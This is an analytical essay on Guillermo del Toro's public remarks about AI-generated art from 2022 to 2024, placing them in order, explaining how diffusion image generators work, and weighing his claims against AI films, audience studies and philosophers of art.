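# Guillermo del Toro's Remarks on AI Art and "Natural Stupidity", 2022 to 2024

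## What del Toro said about AI, and when

Guillermo del Toro is a Mexican film director. Most of his films are about monsters, including *Pan's Labyrinth*, *Pacific Rim* and *The Shape of Water*, which won the Academy Awards for best picture and best director. In 2022 he released *Guillermo del Toro's Pinocchio*, a stop-motion film he directed with Mark Gustafson. In stop-motion, animators photograph physical puppets one frame at a time and move them slightly between frames.

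Del Toro's *Pinocchio* won the Oscar for best animated feature in March 2023, and he kept discussing it publicly well into 2024. Over the same period, generative AI came into wide use. This software learns from large collections of existing work and produces new images, video, text or sound on request. Interviewers asked him about it, and he sometimes raised it himself. He called machine images "semi-compelling screensavers", measured the value of art by what people would risk for it, and said on several occasions that he feared natural stupidity, not artificial intelligence. He made these claims at different times and in answer to different questions, so it helps to put them in order before arguing about them.

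### The making of *Pinocchio*

Del Toro's remarks contrast AI with a particular kind of labor, and his main example is *Pinocchio*. At an Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences Q&A, Gustafson said that the production's animators produced about three seconds of film a week "if all went according to plan". Del Toro added that more than 60 units were shooting at the same time. The shoot still took about 1,000 days.

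The film runs 116 minutes, according to the British Film Institute's programme note *Guillermo del Toro's Pinocchio* (2024). One animator producing three seconds a week would need some 2,300 weeks, or about 45 years, to fill that time. Sixty units that all met that target every week would have finished in nine months. The shoot took far longer, so either the units often missed the target or they were not all running for most of it.

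Del Toro did very little of this work himself. The Manchester firm Mackinnon & Saunders built the puppets, and the Portland studio ShadowMachine did most of the animation, with additional work from a center that del Toro runs in Guadalajara. In *Guillermo del Toro's Pinocchio Stop-Motion Behind the Scenes*, DiLillo (2022) warned readers not to be misled by the possessive title, because hundreds of artists made the film. The production also used computers, and the BFI's note describes the result as a synthesis of stop-motion and visual effects.

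Del Toro told an audience in 2023 that animated characters are usually too efficient (quoted in Blood, 2023, *Guillermo del Toro Hopes Success of Animated Films Will Help 'More Adventurous Ones'*). He said an animated figure sits down and picks up a glass of water in four movements, while a living person takes eight and usually fumbles it. So he asked his animators to include the fumbling. He said he hated perfection and wanted things that look as if people had made them.

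He also had a personal stake in stop-motion. He planned his first feature, at the end of the 1980s, as a stop-motion film, and he and his team spent years on the puppets and sets. Then vandals broke into the studio and destroyed everything, and he turned to live action with *Cronos* (1993).

### Image generators in late 2022

*Pinocchio* reached Netflix in December 2022, at the end of the year image generators became popular. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which turned a typed description into a finished picture, had all opened to the public within a few months of one another. ITV News' *AI art generators can't give you 'soul', Oscar-nominated Guillermo del Toro says* explained that these systems trained on a vast collection of digitized artworks and could produce new images in seconds from a smartphone app.

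Artists objected to how the software was trained. Van Gogh could not complain, as ITV News remarked, but some living artists and photographers had begun to fight the companies whose software derived images from their work. They said the software took their pictures and then made it unnecessary to hire them. Critics also complained about the output. The Mary Sue's *One of Film's Most Beloved Directors Says 'Real Art Is Made by Humans'* mentioned portraits that gave people more European features and made women more sexualized.

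All this mainly concerned still pictures. A few people were already using AI for music videos and advertisements, as The Mary Sue noted, but nobody was close to generating a feature film. That had begun to change by 2024, when del Toro made his last remarks in this period. The Playlist's *Guillermo Del Toro Says A.I. Can't Create Art* referred to "compelling videos" that AI had produced over the preceding months. His early answers are therefore about illustration, with film as a later worry, while the screensaver remark is about a technology that could already make moving images.

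In between, the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, was on strike from May to late September 2023. Its demands included limits on the studios' use of AI. All the talks del Toro gave on AI in 2023 after the awards season took place during the strike. GeekTyrant's *Guillermo del Toro Weighs in On A.I* discussed his comments alongside the strike, and Far Out's *Guillermo del Toro is scared of "natural stupidity", not AI* added a new dispute over Marvel's use of AI to make the opening credits of its series *Secret Invasion*.

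### The remarks in order

Del Toro's first remark came in December 2022, when the entertainment site Decider asked him about the controversy over AI art. The Mary Sue quoted his answer at length. He called art "an expression of the soul" and said that illustrations by machines did not interest him. He repeated the artist Dave McKean's hope that AI "cannot draw". He ended with a phrase from the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, "an insult to life itself". Miyazaki was reacting in 2016 to a demonstration of AI animation, which its presenters suggested using for zombies. It reminded him of a friend with a severe disability. Del Toro was more cautious than later retellings suggest, because he said this was what he would think "if that conversation was being had about film".

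Del Toro went further in an interview that the site DiscussingFilm published on 19 December, *Guillermo del Toro on 'Pinocchio' and Tackling Deeper Emotions with Animation* (Delgadillo, 2022). After Delgadillo thanked him and mentioned fighting fascism through art, del Toro replied that some people would like the public to believe that machines can make art and that art is unnecessary, whereas "art is necessary and cannot be made by machines". The published text contains no question about machines before this reply.

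ITV News spoke to him in January 2023, just after the Oscar nominations. He repeated that a machine presented with a human face "cannot draw", though it might mix information, and he accepted that some people might use it for illustration. Art, by contrast, in his view expresses pain and the need to have a voice. He called the machine version of art "almost an affront in the face of the universe". Asked about a time when computers might write and direct films, he said he hoped he would not live to see it.

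In June 2023 del Toro turned from what machines can make to what people should fear. He gave a masterclass at the Annecy animation festival in France. *Guillermo Del Toro on His Future* (Ruimy, 2023), written on 14 June, dates it to 13 June. *Guillermo del Toro* (Annecy Festival, 2023) billed the masterclass as a conversation on animation as one of the most "human mediums" and on the irreplaceable link between animator and artwork. There he made the first version of the stupidity remark. According to Blood, he told an audience of mostly animation students not to "be afraid of any intelligence".

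Ten days later, on 23 June, he put the remark more concisely at the Portland Art Museum, which was showing an exhibition on the making of *Pinocchio*. Portland Art Museum's *Guillermo del Toro in Conversation* (2023) lists the event as a sold-out, hour-long conversation with the curator Amy Dotson. "I don't fear artificial intelligence, I fear natural stupidity," he said, while speaking hopefully about young artists who press on despite the hardships. The News International's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro is afraid of stupidity, not artificial intelligence* included his comments about young artists, which shorter reports left out.

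Del Toro used the line again in a talk about animation at the Toronto film festival in September 2023. Rajput (2023) reported in *Guillermo del Toro on "autobiographical" art of Ghibli and Disney animation* that he had just been praising Miyazaki for still drawing his storyboards by hand. Del Toro added that anyone who wanted films made by AI was welcome to them.

Del Toro made the screensaver remark and the comment about risk together in 2024, on stage at BFI Southbank, the British Film Institute's cinema in London. In an October 2025 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, while promoting *Frankenstein*, he said again that his concern was natural stupidity. WBHM's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI* took its headline from another of his answers.

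### Dating the screensaver remark

It is easy to date the screensaver remark two years too early, because del Toro made it in a Q&A after a screening of *Pinocchio*, which sounds like part of the 2022–23 press tour. He also spoke about the film at BFI Southbank during that awards season, on 27 January 2023, with Gustafson as a guest (BFI, 2023).

The Playlist places the remark in the cinema's Stop Motion season, which rules out that evening. According to the BFI's announcement, the season ran from 1 August to 9 October 2024 and included a screening of *Pinocchio* with del Toro on stage. Santiago Cortes, in *Guillermo del Toro's Stunted Techno-Sublime*, also dates the remark to 2024.

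The month is less certain, but del Toro most likely spoke in August. The BFI's programme note for the screening, which lists a Q&A with him and describes the evening as a tribute to Gustafson, is dated 18 August. The remark is usually dated to September because the press picked it up then, perhaps from a recording. Euronews' *Guillermo del Toro on AI* (2024) carried it on 23 September, five weeks after the date on the programme note. Scott's *Guillermo del Toro Just Exposed the Biggest Problem With AI Movies* refers to an "hour-long sit-down" with the institute, which would fit this account.

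Scott's article misreports an earlier remark. It misdates the Decider interview to 2023 and reports that del Toro called AI-assisted animation an insult to life itself. It omits his "if", so a remark about a possible future reads as a verdict on existing work.

### How far to trust the wording

The most reliable sources are the interviews that outlets conducted and published themselves, such as those by DiscussingFilm and ITV News. Nearly everything else comes from live remarks that reporters wrote down and other sites then copied, so a single report can look like several independent ones.

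Blood, GeekTyrant and Euronews all quote del Toro as saying in his Annecy masterclass that stupidity is natural, and then, "Be afraid of stability. That's the real enemy." "Stability" makes little sense after two sentences about stupidity, and "stupidity" is probably what he said or meant. The agreement among the three outlets doesn't confirm the word, since they very likely share a source. Dread Central's *Guillermo del Toro Says Contemporary Animation Has Been "kidnapped by a bunch of hoodlums"* credits its own quotations from the masterclass to *The Hollywood Reporter*. Cartoon Brew (2023) gives an independent account but omits the comments on AI.

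Reports of del Toro's remarks at Toronto differ in ways that affect their meaning. Rajput quotes him as "more worried" about natural stupidity, which leaves room for some worry about AI. Screen Daily's *Guillermo del Toro addresses AI fears at TIFF* has only "worried about natural stupidity", which leaves less. Film Stories' *Guillermo del Toro offers his take on artificial intelligence, animation*, drawing on *The Hollywood Reporter*, follows the line with "It's just a tool, right?", where "it" appears to mean AI. Rajput also reports him talking about tools, but just before the line, and there he means the digital aids that Miyazaki uses on his hand-drawn films. He may have said both things, but the only evidence that he once accepted AI as an ordinary tool is one second-hand sentence.

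The London remarks are more reliably recorded. Euronews, The Playlist and Scott quote them with only small differences in grammar and order. The wording of the stupidity remark changes from one occasion to the next, but its gist is well established, because he made it at three separate events in 2023 and again to NPR two years later. That is enough to support arguments about his general position, but not arguments that depend on a single word, such as "tool" or "stability".

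## Can AI make images that move people?

Del Toro has made three objections to machine-made art. He objects to the process, saying that a machine mixes information that already exists and "cannot draw". His screensaver remark is about quality. On the same London stage, he also made a claim about the art's effect on viewers. The Playlist quotes him asking how much people would pay for those screensavers and whether anyone would cry at them over a lost son, a lost mother or a misspent youth, and then answering himself with an obscenity.

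A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Photographs make people cry even though a camera doesn't draw, and many skilled draftsmen make work that moves no one. Better software could prove del Toro wrong about quality and effect, but only partly wrong about process, because that claim is partly about what he is willing to call drawing or art.

### Whether a machine can draw

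In December 2022, del Toro said that AI can "interpolate information" but can never capture a feeling or the softness of a human face, as quoted by The Mary Sue. A few sentences earlier in the same answer, which borrowed "cannot draw" from Dave McKean, he had dismissed machine illustration as "the extrapolation of information". Strictly, to interpolate is to estimate a value between known ones and to extrapolate is to go beyond them, but he probably meant neither word technically. His later phrase to ITV News, "mix information", is closer to the common complaint that the software only has what other people put into it.

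DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a picture and have a neural network estimate the original. They repeat this with an enormous number of captioned pictures and with every amount of noise, from a light grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the software starts with static. The network estimates a clean picture from it, the software shifts the static slightly toward that estimate, and the process repeats. A few dozen rounds produce a finished picture. The network also receives the user's description in every round, which steers its estimates.

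Interpolation is a fair name for the training task. Suppose the training pictures are y₁ to yₙ, and the network is given a picture x with noise of strength σ. The guess at the original picture with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of the training pictures, with each yᵢ weighted in proportion to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²). The closer a training picture is to the noisy one, the more it counts. Under heavy noise, the best guess is a blur of many pictures. As the noise falls, one picture gets nearly all the weight. Software that followed this rule exactly would never make anything new, because it would always end up at one of its training pictures.

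Real generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost unchanged. Usually they produce new pictures, because the network cannot store the whole collection and has to rely on regularities across many pictures, such as how light falls on a cheek. The pictures are new because the network does its training task imperfectly. "Interpolation" describes this loosely. Everything the network has learned about faces came from other people's pictures and captions, so the word is partly right. It is misleading if it suggests averaging the pictures themselves, since averaging two portraits produces a double exposure rather than a new face.

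Mixing existing material can't be the whole complaint, because del Toro's *Pinocchio* does it too. He told Delgadillo that his team used parts of Carlo Collodi's 1883 novel that other adapters had left out, including the black rabbits that come for the dead puppet. They also reversed the moral, so that Pinocchio doesn't have to change to be loved, whereas in the novel he must change to become a lovable, real boy. Nothing in a diffusion model corresponds to del Toro's disagreement with Collodi, though the person writing the prompt may well disagree with a source in the same way.

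Someone who draws a face looks at it, makes a mark and looks again. A diffusion model has no sitter and makes no marks, and the whole picture sharpens at once. In that sense del Toro was right that the model doesn't draw. But an engineer could make a robot arm do all of those things with a camera and a pen, and he probably still wouldn't be satisfied. He told ITV News that the machine also can't give you "the soul" or "the very act of creation", and he told Delgadillo that the only art he recognizes is an expression of the soul. (Cartoon Brew's *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose To AI* reports that by 2026 he was putting more weight on the long development of an idea before any image is ready.) A better machine couldn't refute his claim about the soul, because it is a definition of art that people can share or not.

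His remark about the softness of a human face, however, was a prediction about results, and it was already shaky when he made it. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. They were right 48% of the time, about the same as chance. Making a convincing synthetic photograph isn't the same as making a portrait with feeling in it, but viewers couldn't see whatever the synthetic faces lacked.

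### What Miyazaki had been shown

People now quote "an insult to life itself", the phrase del Toro borrowed from Miyazaki, as a verdict on AI art in general, but Miyazaki was looking at something quite different from an image generator. In a documentary that the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed on 13 November 2016, Nobuo Kawakami, the president of the internet company Dwango, presents an experiment from the company's AI laboratory. Loveridge (2016), in *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*, describes a program that learned to move a human model forward, and to do it faster, while ignoring pain. Tokyo Reporter's *Hayao Miyazaki blasts animators on NHK over AI-generated 'zombie' clip* adds that the figures used their heads as feet because the program did not treat the head as important, which explains the disgust.

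By Kawakami's account, his team had taught the program to move faster, not to imitate artists. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* describes a 3D model whose movements came from AI instead of an animator, so the program didn't make pictures either. Miyazaki objected that the people responsible had no idea what pain is. He was thinking of his disabled friend, for whom even a high five is hard. He was using computer graphics on his own new short film at the time, so he wasn't rejecting computers as such. The usual English version of his remark may be firmer than what he said. Tokyo Reporter has him say that it feels like "some sort of insult toward life".

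A later moment in the same documentary fits del Toro's argument better. A member of the Dwango team says they want a machine that can draw like a person, and Miyazaki then says that the end of the world feels close because people are losing confidence in themselves. Far Out's *Guillermo del Toro echoes Hayao Miyazaki in damnation of AI animation* presents this remark as Miyazaki's immediate reply to the plan. According to Tokyo Reporter, however, the documentary cuts to Miyazaki at his drawing board before he says it, so it is not clear what he was answering.

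The two directors do share a view about pain. Del Toro told ITV News that art exists to express it. But Miyazaki spoke six years before the generators del Toro was asked about, so his remarks aren't evidence of what they can do. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, users flooded social media with pictures in the style of Miyazaki's Studio Ghibli, 404 Media reported.

### From screensavers to feature films

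Del Toro's phrase "semi-compelling screensavers" was unkind but not absurd in September 2024. Publicly available video generators, such as Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and Kling, typically made silent clips of five or ten seconds. OpenAI had shown clips of up to a minute from Sora that February but had not yet released the model. A character's face or clothes tended to change from one clip to the next, which made it hard to tell a story. In its commentary on the remark, Inverse accepted that AI could make dubbing and visual effects easier, but not that it could draw a true emotional response from an audience.

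Two years later, cinemas are showing AI-generated features. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science-fiction film from the Chinese company Bona Film Group, opened in China on 23 October 2026. Chen (2026), in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, reports that its makers generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images and went through over 100 versions of the whole film. At first they had to find out whether they could create particular scenes at all, but later they could concentrate on making the scenes convincing. The technology in general progressed in much the same way over those two years. Images that looked fine on a phone often failed on a cinema screen, so reviewers checked the film frame by frame. Chen writes for the state-run *Global Times* and relies on the producers, who had a commercial interest in promoting the film.

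In early December, Zack London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles, with a wider release due in January. London built his following with AI clips on the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, describes the film as an anthology set in a dystopian future. Generative AI made every image. CBS News' headline, *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), is true only of the United States, since *Sanxingdui* came first. People still did much of the work. bdnews24's *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) mentions human voices and music and a crew of about 31, who by London's account worked 60-hour weeks for a year. The Academy won't consider the film for the animation Oscar that *Pinocchio* won, because the category's rules require human craft.

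Del Toro's screensaver remark no longer describes what the software can produce, which now includes feature films with characters and plots. He spoke only of what AI "has demonstrated", so his claim was limited to what it had done by then. It is less clear whether these films are any good. Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, found mixed reactions to *Sanxingdui* on Chinese social media. One viewer felt "totally traumatized". Another was impressed that AI films are cheap and let you tell stories with complete freedom, but said little about the film itself.

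Films that advertise their AI may also be poor examples of what it can do. Ben Affleck has said he used AI for "lots of things" in *Animals*, his crime thriller for Netflix, but that he hesitates to say which because films are meant to keep up an illusion. If audiences don't notice the best AI images in films, they will judge the technology mainly by its failures.

### Would anyone pay?

The box-office results of *Sanxingdui* seem to support del Toro. The film had taken about $180,000 by its fourth day, against a budget of $1.5 million. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) reported in November that it had not earned enough to cover even the fees for running the AI. Cinemas had given it a wide release, with more than 10,000 screenings scheduled for the opening day alone, according to Lang (2026) in *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese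 Box Office*. Even if those had been the only screenings, the four-day takings would average about $18 per screening, the price of a few tickets.

Lang compares the flop with *Niu Lai*, a low-budget animated feature that the director Xin Yumeng made with his mother. It earned roughly $1,150 in its first ten days, and went on to earn nearly $10 million after clips of its crude models and stiff movement spread online. Del Toro says he hates perfection, so he might like the film's success. But many people went to laugh at it, and Lang warns against drawing any general rule from the two films. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that Chinese audiences stayed away from *Sanxingdui* because its images weren't polished enough.

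The film's flop is also weak evidence about how it affects viewers, because hardly anyone saw it. People decided beforehand not to go. Chen reports that some who watched the trailer asked why they should pay for images that seemed to cost almost nothing to make. That objection is to where the images came from, and it would keep people away even if the film were a masterpiece.

The situation is very different on phones. Ganglani cites a report that AI generated over 95% of the more than 120,000 microdramas (short serials for social media) released in China in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier the share was close to zero. These figures cover releases, not viewers, and a microdrama can now cost as little as $3,000, so a producer can get by with a small audience for each. But companies would be unlikely to make over 100,000 of them in three months if nobody watched. People evidently will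 spend time on AI stories, even if they won't pay to see them in a cinema.

By its own figures, the music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of everything it receives on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, and Deezer withholds royalties from the fraudulent plays it catches. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

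Deezer's figures partly reflect its own policy. It keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners mostly have to look for them. Each day's uploads also compete with everything already in the catalog. And if most uploaders are after fraudulent royalties, as Deezer believes, they have little reason to make anything worth hearing. The figures do rule out public demand so strong that people seek out AI music despite all this. They don't measure what listeners would choose on equal terms, or what they would pay, since subscribers don't buy individual tracks.

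### Would anyone cry?

The fair way to test del Toro's claim about tears is a blind comparison, in which people judge works without being told whether a human or a machine made them. Deezer commissioned one for music from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025, with quotas to match each country's population (Deezer, 2025). Participants heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% couldn't tell which was which.

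The 3% pass rate is oddly low. If passing meant labeling all three songs correctly, one person in eight would have passed by guessing. Unless the survey counted "don't know" as a failure, many listeners must have made the same mistake, perhaps taking the AI songs for human. Deezer also licenses software that detects AI music, so it profits from the finding that people can't detect it by ear. Even taken at face value, the test measured whether people could tell the songs apart, not whether the songs moved them. Someone might well be more moved by the real song without being able to say why.

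In an earlier experiment, *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?*, Demmer and colleagues (2023) asked people what they felt when looking at abstract black-and-white images, some made by artists and some by a computer. Viewers reported emotions in response to both kinds, even when they believed a computer had made the image, but the artists' images produced stronger ones. These results partly support both sides. However, the feelings were mild reactions to abstract patterns, far weaker than grief, and the computer images were made before the current generators existed.

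The new feature films can't settle the question either. If someone cries at *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the cause may be the actors' voices or the music, both of which people supplied. The label effect, in which people judge a work differently once they learn who or what made it, could also explain why nobody cries. A better test would give the same script, voices and score to a human animation team and an AI one, and show the results to audiences who didn't know which was which.

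A single weeping viewer would be enough, though, to refute Del Toro's claim. That viewer is more likely to be watching an AI likeness of someone who has died than an original AI story. *As Deep as the Grave* uses AI to bring back a younger Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, and anyone can now animate an old photograph of a parent. Some bereaved people have very likely cried at such clips. Del Toro could reply that they are crying about the parent and not about the image. But a father who has lost a son and cries at *Pinocchio*, in which Geppetto loses his, is also crying about someone who isn't in the film.

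## Risk and effort as the measure of art

Euronews quotes del Toro as saying that the value of art lies in "how much would you risk to be in its presence", not in "how much it costs and how little effort it requires". He made the remark on the same London stage where he asked who would cry at a screensaver.

Here del Toro was dismissing two selling points of AI images, that they are cheap and that they take little effort. This can sound like praise for hard work, but he did not say that expensive or laborious art is better. The "you" is someone who wants to see or hear the work, so as worded the measure is the audience's risk, not the artist's labor.

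Soviet readers took real risks for art, since they could go to prison for passing around typed copies of banned books. A Netflix subscriber risks nothing by watching *Pinocchio*, so the test has to be what she would risk if the film were forbidden or far away. Even then it measures devotion, which football clubs and saints' relics also inspire. It doesn't exclude AI work either, because a bereaved father might risk a great deal to keep an AI clip of his dead son, and by this measure the clip would outrank most paintings.

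### What the artist puts in

To rule out AI, del Toro needs a claim about the person who makes the work, and he has made several on other occasions. He told ITV News that art exists to express pain. Rajput reported that in Toronto in September 2023, del Toro said "you know when the movie was hurting the person that made it" and when somebody is only posing. He was talking about Miyazaki, whose mother was in hospital with a spinal disease and who saw the bombing of his city. Del Toro finds these experiences in film after film of Miyazaki's.

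Del Toro had also talked about the maker's risk years earlier. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Fantasia Fest* (2016) quotes him on why he thinks horror has to come very close to ridicule: "if you don't risk it, the image doesn't have the power". The director risks having the audience laugh at his monster.

His harshest comment on people who use AI also comes from Toronto. According to Film Stories, he asked why not just buy a printer, print the *Mona Lisa* "and say you made it". This misdescribes the software, since generators rarely copy a single picture, but it works better as a remark about credit. Someone who types a request and accepts the result is in much the same position as Francesco del Giocondo, the merchant who probably commissioned the *Mona Lisa* but did not claim to have painted it.

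Together these remarks suggest an argument, though del Toro has never set it out in one place:

1. Art is valuable because it expresses something its maker felt, above all pain.
2. Expressing this costs the maker something, such as months of work or the risk of looking ridiculous.
3. Audiences can tell when a maker has paid that cost, which is why they would take risks for the work themselves.
4. An image generator feels nothing and has nothing to lose, and people who use one avoid most of the cost.
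5. Generated images therefore lack what makes art valuable.

Del Toro is too quick to apply what is true of the software to the person using it. A generator feels nothing, but neither does a camera. A widow who spent a year using a generator to get a picture of her husband's last days right would have felt a great deal, and she might also risk ridicule. Zack London's crew also spent a year on their AI film. Del Toro has a good case against someone who types one line and posts the result, but a much weaker one against people like these.

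### Tolstoy, Benjamin and Dutton

Tolstoy made a similar argument in *What Is Art?* (1898). He defined art as passing on a feeling one has lived through, using outward signs such as words, colors or movements, so that other people feel it too. His example is a boy who has met a wolf and tells the story so that his listeners share his fear. The boy may have made up the wolf, provided he has really been afraid of one. Tolstoy thought the artist's sincerity mattered most in passing on a feeling, and he considered works pieced together from earlier works to be counterfeits.

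Del Toro could accept nearly all of that, but Tolstoy did not respect effort for its own sake. He begins the book at an opera rehearsal, where a conductor screams abuse at exhausted performers, and he wonders what could justify so much labor on something so silly. By his definition, whether a song is art depends on whether it passes on a feeling, not on whether it took ten minutes or ten years to write.

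Del Toro's phrase about being in the presence of art recalls the German critic Walter Benjamin. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (1936), Benjamin argued that even a perfect copy lacks the original's presence in time and space, including its history. He called this missing quality the "aura" and traced it back to religious ritual, in which only priests could see certain statues. Del Toro's measure would also apply to pilgrims, who took risks to be in the presence of sacred objects.

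Walter Benjamin's argument about original artworks is harder to apply to a film director's work. He thought it made no sense to ask for the authentic print of a photograph, and he took the same view of film. He also welcomed much of the change that mechanical reproduction brought, because it freed art from ritual. By his account, nobody who streams del Toro's *Pinocchio* is in the presence of an original, though the puppets come closest to being one.

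The *Mona Lisa* remark is closest to "Artistic Crimes" (1979), an essay by the philosopher Denis Dutton about what is wrong with a forgery that nobody can tell from the real thing. Dutton argued that every work of art is the result of a performance, and that people admire it partly for the problems the artist solved and the obstacles she overcame. If a listener is dazzled by a pianist's speed and then learns that an engineer sped up the recording, he has good reason to think less of the pianist, even though the sound hasn't changed. A forger and the man with the printer both misrepresent an achievement in the same way.

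This supports del Toro's view better than pain does, because it explains why the way a work was made can matter even when nobody can see it. It is also more favorable to AI than he would like. Someone who is open about using a generator misrepresents nothing, and Dutton would then ask how much she achieved with it.

### Do people value effort?

Psychologists use the term "effort heuristic" for people's tendency to rate a work more highly when they believe more effort went into it. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) introduced the term and reported three experiments. In the first, people read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated it more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In the second, people compared two paintings by Deborah Kleven. Half were told that one had taken 4 hours and the other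 26, and half were told the reverse. They tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts did so as much as novices.

These results have only partly held up. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments and confirmed the result for paintings but not for poems. A revised version of the poem experiment, with participants from a different online service, gave mixed results.

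In Kruger's third experiment, participants rated a piece of medieval armor that had supposedly taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours. The stated hours made more difference to people who saw a blurry picture of the armor than to people who saw a sharp one. Participants were probably using the hours to guess at a quality they couldn't see, since the sharpness of the picture shouldn't have mattered if they valued labor for its own sake. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, this habit is sensible because longer work usually does give better results, though it can mislead when a good idea comes quickly.

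Research on label effects bears more directly on AI. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 pictures and told them that humans had made some and AI the rest. AI had made all of them, and the researchers assigned the labels at random for each person, so only the labels could account for any difference in ratings. The human label had small effects on ratings of liking and beauty, raising them by 0.17 and 0.22 standard deviations. It raised ratings of profundity by 0.47 and worth by 0.61. People enjoyed pictures they believed AI had made almost as much, but thought they were worth a good deal less, which is roughly the distinction del Toro draws between decoration and art.

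In a second experiment, 148 people also rated how much effort they thought had gone into each picture. Holding several other ratings constant, each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale was associated with 0.11 more points of liking when the picture was labeled as AI-made and 0.23 more when it was labeled as human-made. Effort seemed to matter about twice as much when people believed a person had made the picture. However, Bellaiche and colleagues didn't control how much effort people perceived, so participants may have imagined more work behind the pictures they already liked.

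More recent evidence casts some doubt on del Toro's claim that you can tell when a film was hurting its maker. In late 2024, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged which of 50 pictures were made by humans and which by AI, then chose their favorite. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed the answers of 9,152 people. Respondents believed a human had made their favorite picture 76.6% of the time, while other readers believed this of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The gap was almost the same for AI and human pictures. Among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80% of those thought a human had made it.

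Some readers may have chosen their favorite from the pictures they had already decided were human-made. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a poetry experiment where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. People seem to take being moved as a sign that a person made the work, and they do so about as readily when they are wrong. A viewer who senses a director's pain may be making the same inference.

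Audiences also learn about effort from sources other than the work. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 51.5% of participants agreed that perfect results without a visible process feel less meaningful. The sign of effort they recognized most often was a video of the creative process, ahead of the time spent on the work. If that is typical, some of the admiration for the labor in *Pinocchio* comes from its publicity, including the museum exhibition about how it was made.

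None of these studies can show that people are right to value effort. In Kruger's and Bellaiche's experiments, the works stayed the same and only the information about them changed. A critic who thinks that all the value is in the work itself will conclude that the participants made a mistake. Someone who agrees with Dutton will conclude that they reasoned well from false information, like a buyer who pays more for a brass ring because the seller calls it gold. Both accounts predict the same ratings, so choosing between them requires an argument about what art is for.

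### Wasted effort, cameras and budgets

Effort and pain often produce nothing worth having, as del Toro knows from the puppets that vandals destroyed. TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) quotes him calling *Pan's Labyrinth*, one of his most admired films, the "second worst filmmaking experience of my life". He was also miserable making *Mimic* (1997), on which he fought the studio, but few people would rank it as highly.

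Del Toro can reply that the maker's risk and effort are necessary for art but don't measure how good it is. This is a reasonable position, but he doesn't always keep to it. In a 2026 masterclass reported in BFI's *Guillermo del Toro's advice for young filmmakers*, he said that the more human hands touch something, "the more an object of art it is". Taken literally, this would rank a superhero film with a thousand effects artists above an etching by Goya.

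Photography also reduced the labor of making images, and it met similar contempt. In 1859 Baudelaire called it the refuge of painters who were too untalented or lazy to finish their studies. Del Toro has at least a partial answer to this comparison with AI. In a session with Reddit users that Cartoon Brew reported in September 2026, he estimated that 30% of a great image happens by accident, as when a drop of water hits the lens. He admired Christopher Nolan for putting Matt Damon in a real storm at sea for *The Odyssey*. A photographer does less work than a painter but still has to be present, and unplanned things can happen in front of the camera. An AI generator may also surprise its user, but its images don't record anything that happened in front of it.

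Filmmakers can fake accidents, however. Del Toro recalled James Cameron saying he had added lens flares to a shot in *Terminator 2* because audiences believe an image with an accident in it. Del Toro says the best accidents are the ones nobody seeks, but he planned the fumbling in *Pinocchio*.

Critics have also applied del Toro's standards to his own recent work. Ruimy (2026), in *Guillermo del Toro Warns AI Is Leading Us Toward "Cinema Illiteracy"*, complains that films such as *Frankenstein* are so glossy and full of computer imagery that AI could have made them. This conflates computer imagery with AI generation. Digital artists decide what a creature looks like and how it moves, which is slow, skilled work even without clay models. Del Toro has shot digitally since *Pacific Rim* and has never claimed to reject computers. *Frankenstein* also used miniatures, as Gizmodo's *Guillermo del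 Toro on Generative AI* points out. But Ruimy's complaint does count against the idea that audiences can tell how much effort and risk went into a film, because it suggests that months of skilled work can look like AI output.

The objection about money is harder to answer. Ruimy notes that del Toro has had more than $100 million for each of his recent films. He contrasts him with Roger Avary, the co-writer of *Pulp Fiction*, who dismissed del Toro's criticism of AI as the "last ditch of a desperate critic". The A.V. Club's *Pulp Fiction's Roger Avary said "AI" and got funding for three movies* quotes Avary as saying it is "almost impossible" to get a traditional film made. After he set up a company to make AI films, he attracted investors and soon had three films in production. Film Threat's *They Don't Even Know Why They Hate AI* calls del Toro's refusal to use the technology "aesthetic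 aristocracy".

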